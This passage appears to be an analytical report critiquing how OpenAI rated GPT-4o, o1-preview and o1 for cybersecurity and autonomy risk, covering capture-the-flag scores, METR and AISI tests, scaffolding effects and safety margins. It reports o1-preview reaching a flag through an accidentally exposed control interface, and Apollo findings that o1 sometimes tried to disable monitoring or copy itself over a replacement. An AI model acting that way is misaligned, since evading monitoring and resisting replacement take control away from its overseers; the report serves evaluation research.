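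But OpenAI could still state its own standard without an agreed one. Publishing a cut-off before a study, even an arbitrary one, prevents a company from choosing one that suits the results and lets others argue for a different number. OpenAI had reported its GPT-4 study in detail in January 2024, giving its level of concern, repeating the analysis with other cut-offs and explaining what its sample was too small to show. It published much less about the human studies of GPT-4o and o1, which it used to support actual ratings.

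In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. Righetti co-wrote it, and it draws heavily on his earlier checklist, so it partly reflects the views of one of OpenAI's critics. The team also consulted 23 experts, including some from leading AI companies.

To meet the standard in full, a company must say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. If people mark the answers, it must also report:

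- who the markers were and how many took part
- whether they knew which answers came from a model
- how it settled disagreements
- how closely the markers agreed, preferably with a statistic

The company should also say what results would have led it to assign a higher risk level and describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good report, in which an imaginary company discloses that three of its eight safety staff disagreed with the risk assessment and explains how it responded.

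OpenAI cannot fairly be faulted for not following a standard that did not yet exist, but the criteria show what readers of the 2024 cards would have needed to check its judgements. Secrecy is a poor excuse for most of the gaps, since disclosing a cut-off or the number of markers would not help anyone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving dangerous details to an independent body that can vouch for them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with groups such as national AI safety institutes. OpenAI may therefore have had better support for its ratings than the public could see.

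The standard covers only how well a company reports its tests, so a complete report could still describe a bad test. It was written for question sets given to models, and its guidance on trials with people is preliminary. Under that guidance, researchers should report how they defined a novice, how they recruited participants, what training they gave them in using AI and how large an effect the study could detect. Many of the specialists interviewed for the standard doubted that written tasks resemble real attacks closely enough, and OpenAI's 2024 trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o both used written tasks.

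## The Low rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 Low for cybersecurity because they did badly on hacking puzzles that each model attempted alone. But OpenAI defined Medium by how much time a model saves a human attacker, which the puzzles did not measure, and it published no trials with people to support the ratings. Its scores for o1-preview also changed a great deal within three months.

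### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, contestants attack a deliberately vulnerable system, such as a website or an encrypted file, to find hidden text called the flag. Finding the flag shows that the attack worked, so a computer can grade the answer.

OpenAI gave the o1 models challenges at high-school, college and professional level. The challenges involved breaking into web applications, reverse-engineering programs, exploiting memory bugs and cracking ciphers. At the two harder levels, OpenAI's cybersecurity expert kept only challenges that needed at least two linked steps and that nobody could solve by pasting in a textbook example.

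o1-preview and o1 needed only one success in their 12 attempts for a challenge to count as solved. OpenAI had given GPT-4o ten shorter attempts at each of 172 challenges, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model and date of results | High school | College | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, near-final version, September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
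| o1-preview, final version, September 2024 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, new method, December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, near-final version, December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |

OpenAI did not use the high-school set, where the scores look most worrying, in any risk evaluation. The Low rating for o1 therefore depended on its score of 13 per cent at each of the other two levels. OpenAI judged that this performance did not advance real-world hacking enough for a Medium rating, and it did not publish what score would have qualified.

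### Why o1-preview's scores changed

The September scores for o1-preview come from the first edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. The December scores were much higher. Even compared with the higher of the two September results, o1-preview went from 0 to 25 per cent at college level and from 7.3 to 16 per cent at professional level. OpenAI attributed the differences to an updated method, but understated them by writing that the results differed "slightly".

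OpenAI rated o1-preview Low both times. It reported the same number of attempts and rounds as before and did not explain the update. If the new method used better prompts or software, the September test had missed more than half of the professional-level challenges o1-preview could solve. If OpenAI repaired or replaced some challenges, the two sets of scores cannot be compared.

The last stage of training also almost tripled o1-preview's professional score, from 2.5 per cent for the near-final version to 7.3 per cent for the final one. This is the best reason to worry that OpenAI ran its hacking tests on a near-final o1 instead of the released model. The professional score for o1 would have been about 18 per cent if finishing the model had added the same five points, or nearly 40 per cent if it had tripled the score. Both figures are guesses, and OpenAI reported no score for the finished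 model.

In the September results, the final o1-preview, which had safety training, did about as well as the version without it. Refusals therefore probably did not lower its scores much, and they are unlikely to explain much of o1's poor performance either.

### Why o1 scored lower than o1-preview

o1 was meant to be the better model, and Zvi Mowshowitz was among those who wondered why it often did worse than its own preview. Chance may be part of the answer. OpenAI did not say how many college-level challenges it used, only that the professional set was much larger. If there were 24, for example, the gap between 13 and 25 per cent would be just three challenges.

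OpenAI's explanation that o1-preview was better at following instructions is plausible, but it weakens the case for the rating. A model can have the skill to solve a hacking challenge and still fail because it ignores part of its instructions. If OpenAI was right, the score of 13 per cent partly reflected a fault that OpenAI reduced before customers got the model.

Some of the models' successes are also hard to interpret. OpenAI found that o1-preview and its smaller relative o1-mini had solved most of their challenges by shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one, the organisers expected contestants to use an advanced Python programming technique, but a simple one worked. Such solutions may exaggerate the models' skill, but real attackers also look for the easiest way in.

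In one attempt, a version of o1-preview without safety training had to break into a program on another machine, but a bug had stopped that program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that OpenAI had accidentally left open the interface controlling all the challenge programs. It used the interface to start a new copy of the broken program with a command that printed the flag.

OpenAI called this behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary system administration, and said that its test system had remained secure. The open interface was a much easier target than a well-defended company network. Still, the model had changed its plan after a setback, and OpenAI noted that weakness in planning and backtracking had long held AI back in hacking. OpenAI did not see this kind of behaviour in its tests of o1.

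### The American and British tests of o1

US AISI and UK AISI ran separate hacking tests on o1 before its release. Both gave the model Kali Linux and tools for writing code, editing files and examining compiled programs. The version they tested lacked some of the released version's safeguards.

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) takes them from four competitions and measures each one's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. US AISI gave every model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45 per cent of the challenges at least once. The best comparison models, o1-preview and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved 35 per cent, and GPT-4o solved 27.5 per cent.

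The results are fair evidence that o1 has a small lead over Claude. With only 40 challenges, each model's score has a standard error of about 8 points, so the gap between o1's 45 per cent and Claude's 35 per cent could be luck. But the models all faced the same challenges, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate error bars suggest. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, and three in cryptography that no other model did. In total, it solved four that Claude did not. If the two models were equally likely to come out ahead on each of those four, o1 would win them all one time in 16.

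In US AISI's tests, o1 solved 18 of the 24 challenges that a human team had first solved within 75 minutes, and none of the 16 that had taken longer. This supports OpenAI's view that o1 was far from being an expert hacker.

o1 also solved 13 of its 18 challenges in all ten attempts, which suggests that allowing still more attempts would have added little. Longer attempts might have helped more. o1 went on solving new challenges as the number of messages grew, after the other models' scores had begun to level off. OpenAI had stopped each attempt after 60 rounds.

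Cybench includes easier challenges than OpenAI's tests, so the score of 45 per cent does not mean that OpenAI's 13 per cent was badly wrong. Human teams had solved nine of Cybench's 40 challenges in under ten minutes, while OpenAI had screened out trivial ones. Comparing o1 with o1-preview is more informative. In OpenAI's tests o1 did no better than o1-preview, but it did better in US AISI's, after staff had adapted their prompts and software to o1's faults. One would expect this if poor instruction-following had kept o1 from showing some of its skill in OpenAI's tests, but it is not proof, because the challenges were different.

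### The British results by level of skill

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, so a model was less likely to have seen those answers in training. Experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in the field. One non-expert task was to forge a certificate so that a fake website appeared genuine.

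o1 solved 79 per cent of the non-expert challenges in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 90 per cent for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At apprentice level the institutes' report is inconsistent. In the summary, o1 and Claude both score 46 per cent. In the detailed results, Claude scores 46 per cent and o1 only 36 per cent.

The higher figure for o1, 46 per cent, may be the right one, because it equals six of the 13 apprentice challenges, while no whole number out of 13 gives 36 per cent. The report also gives 36 per cent as o1's score for apprentice-level tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. But some of UK AISI's other scores do not match whole numbers of tasks either, so this is only a guess. The difference is about one challenge, and o1 did not beat Claude on either figure.

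UK AISI also tried to measure how well o1 could plan and carry out whole attacks. The model was competent at the non-expert level and failed every task above that level. The institute drew no firm conclusion because it had not designed its automated tests to cover these skills thoroughly.

### How much the institutes may have missed

Limits on time and spending affected all of the institutes' tests. UK AISI also tried only one design for the software around the model, though it knew of others that might have drawn out more of o1's capabilities, and it did not adapt that design to individual challenges. It concluded that it could not assess the upper limit of those capabilities.

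This was because UK AISI could not tell whether o1 failed challenges for lack of skill or because of how the model was set up. More time with o1 would have helped with that. UK AISI had few challenges above apprentice level and only two at expert level, but harder challenges would not have helped, because o1 was already failing more than half of the apprentice ones.

The prompts may also have limited o1's performance. UK AISI told the model very little, often just an address where it would find a flag, to keep the challenges difficult. A criminal would have good reason to tell o1 everything they knew about the target.

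### The comparison with models already on sale

In most of UK AISI's tests, o1 performed within the margin of error of the best publicly available models. If that is a fair picture, o1 gave attackers little that they could not already get from Claude, which is a good argument that releasing it did not add much danger.

The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a weaker argument for the Low rating. OpenAI defined its levels by what a model can do for an attacker, regardless of what competitors had already released. If o1 and Claude both doubled a hacker's speed, both would meet OpenAI's definition of Medium. The comparison shows only that o1 probably deserved the same rating as Claude, which OpenAI had not rated.

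The institutes also warned that their software might suit some models better than others, which may have put o1 at a disadvantage, since it was the model with the tool-calling faults. They added that they had mostly not adjusted for differences in running costs, which could have made o1 look better than its rivals if it cost more to run.

Scores on such challenges rose steeply in later models. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI has since rated several models High, and in 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for a newer one. But these were new models, so their scores are weak evidence of what better testing would have found in o1. The re-scoring of o1-preview is more relevant because its professional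 score doubled without any change to the model.

### Whether testing a model alone can show that it is Low

The Medium threshold concerns people working with the model, and OpenAI's example was halving the time they need. Even a perfect measurement of how well o1 hacks alone would therefore not have settled its rating.

A high capture-the-flag score by a model working alone would be good evidence of Medium, since an attacker who can hand a task to a model saves nearly all the time it would have taken him. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model is below Medium, because it doesn't measure how much the model speeds up the work the attacker still does himself. Suppose that o1 can do 13 per cent of an attacker's work without help and is useless for the rest. He still has to do the other 87 per cent, so he is only about 1.15 times as fast. But if o1 also cuts the time he needs for that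 remaining work by 43 per cent, his total time falls to about half (0.87 × 0.57 ≈ 0.5), and o1 meets OpenAI's example of Medium.

OpenAI said that o1 often failed after a sensible start, so it may have helped substantially with the rest of the work. A skilled hacker could correct many of its mistakes in a few minutes and keep the useful parts. But checking a model's bad ideas also takes time, and an expert may already know everything o1 gets right.

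In extra tests, UK AISI found one example of useful advice. When a technique that o1-preview had recommended might set off security alarms, the model could warn the user and explain how to avoid doing so. The institute thought o1 could probably do the same. Staying undetected is one of the tasks in the definition of Medium, but the example does not show how much time such advice would save.

o1 also did not clearly fit OpenAI's definition of Low. A model is Low only if it "cannot meaningfully execute elements of cyber operations" and helps attackers with nothing beyond tasks such as translation and data analysis. o1 solved most of the non-expert challenges in the British tests, and some of these required it to write a working attack. OpenAI could reply that simple puzzles are not real operations, and that some of its examples involve well-defended targets. Whether o1 fitted Low therefore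 depends on how much weight one gives to "meaningfully". A model that can carry out a few simple attacks but does not make professionals much faster fits neither Low nor Medium well, just as GPT-4o fell between the two definitions for biological weapons.

In the mock scorecard in its framework, OpenAI had sketched two trials that would test for Medium directly. In one, security professionals would look for flaws in web servers with and without a GPT model. In the other, people in a hacking contest would have help from a version of ChatGPT that could run commands on the target machine. OpenAI reported neither kind of trial for GPT-4o, o1-preview or o1.

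Such a trial need not be large, because a doubling of speed is a big effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly 16 × (σ/δ)² people, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of people's times and δ is the size of the effect on the same scale. If professionals' times typically vary by a factor of two, σ and δ are equal and 16 people per group would be enough. OpenAI had recruited 100 people for its biology trial of GPT-4. A cybersecurity trial would need skilled hackers, who are expensive, and more than one kind of task, but timing people on a practice network would harm nobody.

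The institutes also tested only what o1 did by itself, so their results cannot fill the gap in OpenAI's evidence. Both recognised this limitation, and US AISI suggested having expert operators use the model, while UK AISI planned trials to measure how much help real attackers might get.

Tests of this kind are better suited to checking whether a model meets the definition of High, which is that it can attack well-defended systems without human help. A model that solves 13 per cent of professional puzzles, in which somebody has planted a flaw for it to find, is unlikely to be able to do that. The evidence is therefore fairly good against a High rating but weak for choosing Low over Medium.

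## The Low rating for model autonomy

OpenAI also rated GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 Low for model autonomy. It judged that o1 was not good enough at copying itself out of the company's control, improving itself or acquiring resources to count as Medium. But a model can also reach Medium just by completing well-specified programming tasks on a small code base, and o1 could do many such tasks. Eight weeks after releasing o1, OpenAI (2025) rated a smaller model, o3-mini, Medium for autonomy because of its programming ability.

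### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI ran four kinds of autonomy tests on o1. One used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. o1 beat GPT-4o by 18 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 10 points on first attempts at the coding problems. OpenAI also reported how often the models solved a coding problem at least once in 128 attempts. This is a fair measure because the interview question includes the checks a correct program must pass, so a candidate could write many programs and submit one that passes.

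SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary programming work. It contains 500 bugs that people reported in real software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. o1 solved 40.9 per cent of the problems on an average attempt, and o1-preview solved 41.3 per cent. o1 had no tools for running code or editing files, so OpenAI used Agentless, a publicly available scaffold. OpenAI thought a better scaffold, more computing power per problem or fine-tuning would probably raise o1's score.

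In MLE-bench, a model has 24 hours to build a machine-learning system for a past competition on the website Kaggle. OpenAI used 75 competitions and counted how often a model did well enough for at least a bronze medal. With ten attempts at each competition, o1-preview reached that level in 37 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for o1 and 27 per cent for the version of o1 without safety training. With fewer attempts, o1-preview and o1 did about equally well, so o1 gained less from trying again. o1-preview had also outscored o1 in the hacking tests.

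The last set of tests concerned acquiring resources. The models had to rent a powerful processor from a cloud provider, set up a small language model called Mistral 7B on a server, and write a program that gives access to a language model and checks requests through the Bitcoin network. OpenAI chose these tasks because a highly autonomous model would have to manage them before it became dangerous, which makes them rule-out tests. The models did well on many smaller steps but, in OpenAI's judgement, completed none of the main tasks.

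### Checking the passes but not the failures

The automatic grader passed some attempts at the main tasks. OpenAI staff read all of these and found that the models had left out major parts without saying so. In several runs, for example, a model had set up an easier language model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI therefore didn't count any of these attempts as passes.

OpenAI was right to check the successful runs, since the grader alone would have overstated the models' capabilities. But checking only successes can lower a score, never raise it. OpenAI mentioned that o1-preview often refused one of the smaller steps, but it didn't publish how many failures came from refusals, formatting errors or a poor scaffold. METR made such a count for GPT-4o and o1 and found that many of their failures had causes like these.

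### How METR sorted GPT-4o's failures

METR gave GPT-4o 77 tasks of very different lengths. For example, looking up a simple answer on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute, while writing a program to remove near-duplicates from a collection of texts takes about 23 hours. A simple scaffold let GPT-4o run commands and Python code. On average, it scored about as well as people given 30 minutes per task. This comparison is rough because METR had timed at most two people on any task, and their times varied widely.

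Annotators then looked for the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR sorted the mistakes by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real limit on GPT-4o's ability | 68 | 45% |
| Spurious, and fairly easy to fix for tasks in general | 78 | 51% |
| Fixable for one task, perhaps at a cost on others | 6 | 4% |

In one spurious failure, GPT-4o put so much blank space into a command that the command broke. A few lines of error handling in the scaffold could fix this. In another run, it had to find the word behind a scrambled code, but after one attempt it submitted "fence" as a random guess.

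METR also tried to repair ten failed runs in which GPT-4o had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model generate several next actions, and continued with the first that did not have the fault. Four of the runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because GPT-4o got stuck repeating the same action.

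A scaffold could probably make such repairs by itself. GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised all 20 of these unsupported jumps that METR showed it. But with only ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, and METR had picked the runs from tasks where it already expected spurious failures.

### How a small change to the scaffold changed o1's result

According to OpenAI, the earlier checkpoint of o1 that METR tested at first seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best publicly available model in the comparison. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by having it choose among six actions at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than Claude and about as well as people given two hours per task.

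The comparison with Claude slightly favours o1, because Claude had only the simple scaffold. Still, if METR had stopped after its first attempt, it would have had reason to think o1 was less capable than a model already on sale.

METR estimated that, even with the better scaffold, around 70 per cent of o1's remaining failures were probably spurious. Many were failures to use tools correctly, and METR did not know what format OpenAI had trained the model to use for tool calls. OpenAI could have removed this source of error by telling METR the format. o1 also succeeded at a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model complete. METR therefore had good reason not to treat its result as an upper bound on o1's capabilities.

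### How much ability the spurious failures hid

In his post on the o1 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that removing even some of the spurious failures would be a big improvement, and that any caused by the tool format would be very easy to fix. The size of the improvement depends on how many of the affected runs would succeed once the problems were fixed.

Let *s* be the share of runs that succeed, *f* the share of failures that are spurious, and *r* the share of spurious failures that a repair would turn into successes. The corrected success rate is

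*s* + *r* × *f* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that o1 succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs and failed in 60 per cent. The spurious failures, at 70 per cent of all failures, would then be 42 per cent of all runs. If they all became successes, o1's success rate would rise from 40 to 82 per cent.

That figure is almost certainly too high. A METR staff member replied to Mowshowitz that METR uses "spurious" quite broadly, including for problems that small changes to a scaffold would not solve. Based on earlier models, he estimated that a small amount of effort could fix about half of the spurious failures. A repaired run can also still fail for another reason, as six of the ten did in METR's experiment with GPT-4o.

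| Assumption about o1's spurious failures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None repaired | 40% |
| All repaired, and every repaired run succeeds | 82% |
| Half repaired, and every repaired run succeeds | 61% |
| Half repaired, and four in ten repaired runs succeed | 48% |

The last figure may be too low, since METR had repaired only one kind of fault in its GPT-4o runs, and a company with months to work on them could repair several. The staff member also agreed with Mowshowitz's broader worry that such problems could lead testers to underestimate new models. He said a few days' work had substantially improved o1-preview's results as well, and that scaffolds such as AIDE had made it much better at coding after its release. He expected similar gains for o1.

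OpenAI had already used AIDE for MLE-bench, so that test probably missed less of o1's ability than the others did. The two tests closest to the definition of Medium were the resource-acquisition tasks and SWE-bench. OpenAI described the software for the resource-acquisition tasks as a simple harness, and it used Agentless for SWE-bench because o1 lacked tools.

A higher success rate would not by itself have shown that o1 was dangerous, because METR's tasks were easier than the activities it was worried about. METR (2025) dealt with this uncertainty in a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, by relying mainly on its general understanding of what current models could do. On that basis, it thought GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but it did not believe that its evaluations, or the results OpenAI had shared, were enough to rule them out.

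### What Apollo's tests add

Apollo Research also judged that o1 was probably too weak an agent for its scheming to cause a catastrophe, though Apollo had not designed its tests to measure that risk.

Apollo tested how o1 behaved when its goal conflicted with its developers' wishes. According to OpenAI, Apollo usually told o1 to pursue the goal strongly and then let it discover the conflict. When o1 had reason to think it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to switch off the monitoring 5 per cent of the time. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to copy itself over the new model 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did neither in these tests.

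These attempts are relevant because the autonomy rating covers the danger of a model copying itself out of its company's control. But Apollo staged the situations so that scheming would be the best strategy. Because the attempts took place in a test environment, they are weak evidence that o1 could have got past a real company's security, though they do suggest that it would sometimes try to copy itself.

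Apollo's comment about o1's limited ability therefore agrees with OpenAI's Low rating but adds little independent support, because it is an impression of the same ability that METR had found hard to measure. Apollo also recommended monitoring models' reasoning for signs of scheming when companies use them for high-stakes work such as automated AI research, partly to better understand the risk from current models.

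### Why o3-mini was Medium and o1 was Low

o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy. OpenAI said that its performance on SWE-bench Verified showed that it could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks. This is close to the wording of the framework, which makes o3-mini the best available guide to how OpenAI applied the threshold.

The scores don't show a simple advance from o1 to o3-mini:

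| Test | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Agentless, December 2024 | 41.3% | 40.9% | – |
| SWE-bench with Agentless, January 2025 | – | 48% | 39% |
| SWE-bench with OpenAI's internal tools | – | – | 61% |
| MLE-bench, ten attempts | 37% | 24% | Below 27% |

o3-mini did worse than o1 when both used the same scaffold. It scored 61 per cent with an internal scaffold that OpenAI had designed for iterative file editing and debugging and used only for o3-mini. o1-preview also had the best overall score on the resource-acquisition tasks in January.

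o3-mini solved 92 per cent of the interview coding problems at the first attempt, an improvement on the o1 models and some evidence of a real advance. Using tools over many steps is also an important part of autonomy. METR's tests suggest that o1 might have performed poorly with the internal scaffold.

But o1 would have needed to gain only 13 points from better tools to match o3-mini's 61 per cent, and o3-mini scored 22 points higher with such tools than with Agentless. OpenAI used slightly different checkpoints for o3-mini's two scores, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI could have settled the question by running o1 with the internal scaffold, or with a version adapted to o1. Judging by the published results, the rating seems to have changed more because of the scaffold than because of the model. o1 was probably close to the Medium threshold in December, and may already have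 passed it by the standard OpenAI used in January.

o1's own score had also risen by 7 points between the two system cards. OpenAI had reduced the test from 500 problems to 477 in the meantime, but this cannot explain much of the increase. Even if o1 had failed all 23 of the missing problems, leaving them out would have raised its score only to about 43 per cent. OpenAI said that it compared o3-mini with the latest versions of its live models, so some of the remaining 5 points may come from the improvements it made to o1 after the near-final checkpoint.

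A Medium rating for autonomy would not have changed o1's overall rating. It might have changed how OpenAI handled the model, though, because the company cited o3-mini's Medium ratings for autonomy, CBRN and persuasion as a reason for strengthening its safeguards.

OpenAI had better grounds for thinking that o3-mini was below High, though one of its tests was poor evidence. In that test, o3-mini had to reproduce changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's code, and it reproduced none of them. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini failed because it followed instructions poorly and was confused about tool formats. The model kept trying to use a nonexistent tool, even after repeated correction. Many of these failures may have been what METR calls spurious, so the score of zero does not show how well o3-mini could do the engineering.

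OpenAI also became more candid about this problem. In the December card it wrote that further prompting, training or scaffolding "could" bring out more capability than its tests had found, and in January it wrote that they "are likely to" do so.

### Time horizons as a later check

METR has since developed a measure that makes the 2024 models easier to compare with later ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks on which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can keep working.

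To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a person needs time *t* for a task and the model's horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

*AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's first set of results, gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o and 22 minutes for o1-preview. METR's original estimate for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was 94 minutes. o1 came between o1-preview and o3, so its horizon was presumably between theirs.

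These figures look much lower than METR's earlier findings that GPT-4o matched people given 30 minutes per task and o1 matched people given two hours, but the two methods measure different things. Someone who has to stop after 30 minutes scores badly on tasks that take hours and also fails some of the shorter ones, so a model can match that person's average score without completing half of the 30-minute tasks. METR also used different sets of tasks.

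The scaffold affects time horizons as well. METR (2026) ran the same tasks with two sets of testing software and got a horizon for GPT-4o of 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 minutes with the other. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, but a task-by-task comparison of the scores found a statistically significant difference. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR made small changes to its usual scaffold for o1 and o1-preview, so those models' figures already include some of the benefit of better elicitation.

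Even a generous allowance for missed ability would leave o1-preview's horizon fairly short. Suppose that 70 per cent of its failures were spurious, as METR estimated for o1, and that half of these could be fixed and would all become successes. The model would then succeed on 35 per cent of the tasks it had failed at every length. If *β* is 1, its horizon becomes 3.3 times as long, rising from 22 minutes to about 73. That is still far shorter than the month of research that OpenAI gave as the lower end for a real machine-learning project.

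The horizons are less helpful for choosing between Low and Medium. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, and most involve software, so they resemble the programming tasks in the definition of Medium. But OpenAI did not specify how long such a task should take a person or how often the model should succeed. o1-preview was Medium if completing half of all 20-minute tasks is enough, but Low if a model must reliably complete hour-long tasks. GPT-4o's Low rating is easier to defend because its horizon was less than ten minutes.

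Models released since then are far ahead of all three. In January 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. After METR corrected an error in its method in March, its data put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This is more than 100 times GPT-4o's horizon on METR's newer set of tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has not published figures for the newest models.

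Even the generous calculation gives o1-preview a horizon of 73 minutes, only a tenth of Claude Opus 4.6's. Spurious failures may have hidden enough ability to move o1 from Low to Medium, but they are very unlikely to have hidden ability comparable to that of the leading models of 2026.

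## How far below the High threshold the models stood

Ability that the tests missed would have affected a release only if it was enough to put a model over the High threshold. A model that tests below the threshold can also cross it later, when users find better ways to work with it or the company improves it. The gap between a model's test results and the threshold therefore also has to cover any gains before the next test.

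### What the margin has to cover

In the earlier notation, *m* is the measured ability, *e* is the ability that better elicitation would add, and *T* is the threshold. Let *u* be the measurement error and *g* the progress the company makes before its next test. The model stays below High if

*m* + *u* + *e* + *g* < *T*,

which means that the margin, *T* − *m*, must be larger than *u* + *e* + *g*.

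All three terms have examples from 2024. The cloning test had so few questions that *u* was large. METR revealed some of o1's *e* by changing its scaffold. OpenAI's work on instruction following after it tested the near-final o1 is an example of *g*.

Suppose that a company treats 70 per cent on a 100-question test as the mark for High, and its model scores 50 per cent, 20 points below. Luck can move such a score by about 10 points either way. If better prompts later add 8 points and an update adds 5, the model could reach 50 + 10 + 8 + 5 = 73 per cent, which is above the mark.

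Adding up the worst cases is cautious, since they seldom all happen together. The company could estimate a probability instead. Suppose its best guesses are 8 points for *e* and 5 points for *g*, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected later score is 63 per cent, with a combined standard deviation of √(5² + 4² + 3²), or about 7 points. The model then has about a 16 per cent chance of passing 70 per cent.

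Lengthening the test to 400 questions would halve the measurement error but lower the chance of passing 70 per cent only to about 11 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about elicitation and progress, which more questions would not reduce.

These numbers are invented. OpenAI could have done the same calculation with its own figures, but it published neither a High cut-off for its 2024 biology and hacking tests nor any estimate of *e* or *g*.

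### Anthropic's buffer

In 2024 Anthropic tried to build the margin into its tests. Its "red lines" were abilities that would be too dangerous under its existing safeguards, and it designed easier "yellow line" tests that a model should pass well before reaching a red line. According to the discussion under *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company had to pause training and deployment if a model passed a yellow-line test. It could resume once it had stronger safeguards or a new test showed that the model was still below the red line.

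A participant who had helped with Anthropic's forecasts put the gap between the two lines at a factor of six in effective compute. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* explained that Anthropic tested new models when they reached four times the compute of the last model tested. If a model falls just short of a yellow line and its compute then grows fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 of the buffer is left for better elicitation.

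That buffer is small. The 2023 review of enhancements such as tools and scaffolds found that many improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Combined with fourfold growth, a fivefold gain gives a factor of 20, which is well beyond the buffer.

Anthropic's partial remedy was to retest its most capable model every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company later lengthened the interval to six months because the frequent tests had left its teams too little time for thorough ones. The commentary described six months as acceptable for the time being but too long once models came closer to being dangerous.

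OpenAI had promised to retest whenever effective compute more than doubled, which is stricter than Anthropic's fourfold threshold, but it never stated a buffer. By the same arithmetic, a doubling of effective compute combined with a fivefold gain from elicitation would have required a tenfold buffer.

### What the 30 per cent forecast meant

Anthropic also published an estimate of how much its tests of Claude 3 had missed. Its teams estimated a roughly 30 per cent chance that the model would pass at least one CBRN yellow line with three more months of work on elicitation and no additional pretraining. They gave the same figure for the self-replication yellow line and 5 per cent for the cybersecurity one. In the notation above, the forecast covers *e* and leaves out most of *g*.

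The figure is less alarming and less precise than it looks. Passing a yellow line would not have made Claude 3 dangerous, and the participant in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* warned against reading much confidence into the figure. Some of his own uncertainty was about which tests Anthropic would be using three months later, while other forecasters may have been thinking of the tests then in use.

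Another reader asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic acted as if the model had already crossed the line. The participant replied that it was reasonable to continue almost regardless of the forecast, since the yellow line was itself an early warning. He also thought that tying a pause to the forecast would distort it, because forecasters would have a reason to give a low probability if they knew a high one would halt the project.

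That defence is sensible if a company leaves a buffer between the next threshold and the dangerous one. Without a buffer, a model with a 30 per cent chance of crossing the next threshold could have the same chance of crossing the dangerous one.

### OpenAI's promise to forecast

OpenAI had made forecasting part of its framework too. It wrote that many safeguards for High models, such as better security, take time to build, so it would study how dangerous abilities grow and work out when it would need those safeguards. The Preparedness team was to send a monthly report with its forecasts to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

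The release rule applies to a model that reaches High or is "forecasted to reach" it. OpenAI did not specify how likely or how soon that must be. It also wrote that the safeguards must be in place "by the time we hit" High. The rule could mean that a forecast of High blocks a model's release until the safeguards exist, or, more leniently, that OpenAI may release the model now as long as it has the safeguards ready by the time the model reaches High.

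None of the three 2024 system cards gave a probability or a date for reaching High. The nearest thing to a forecast in the o1 card is a remark that the model's ability to help experts plan a known biological threat "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". OpenAI did not say how far off those developments might be. The monthly reports may well have contained proper forecasts, but OpenAI did not publish them.

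### Persuasion, the category with a visible number

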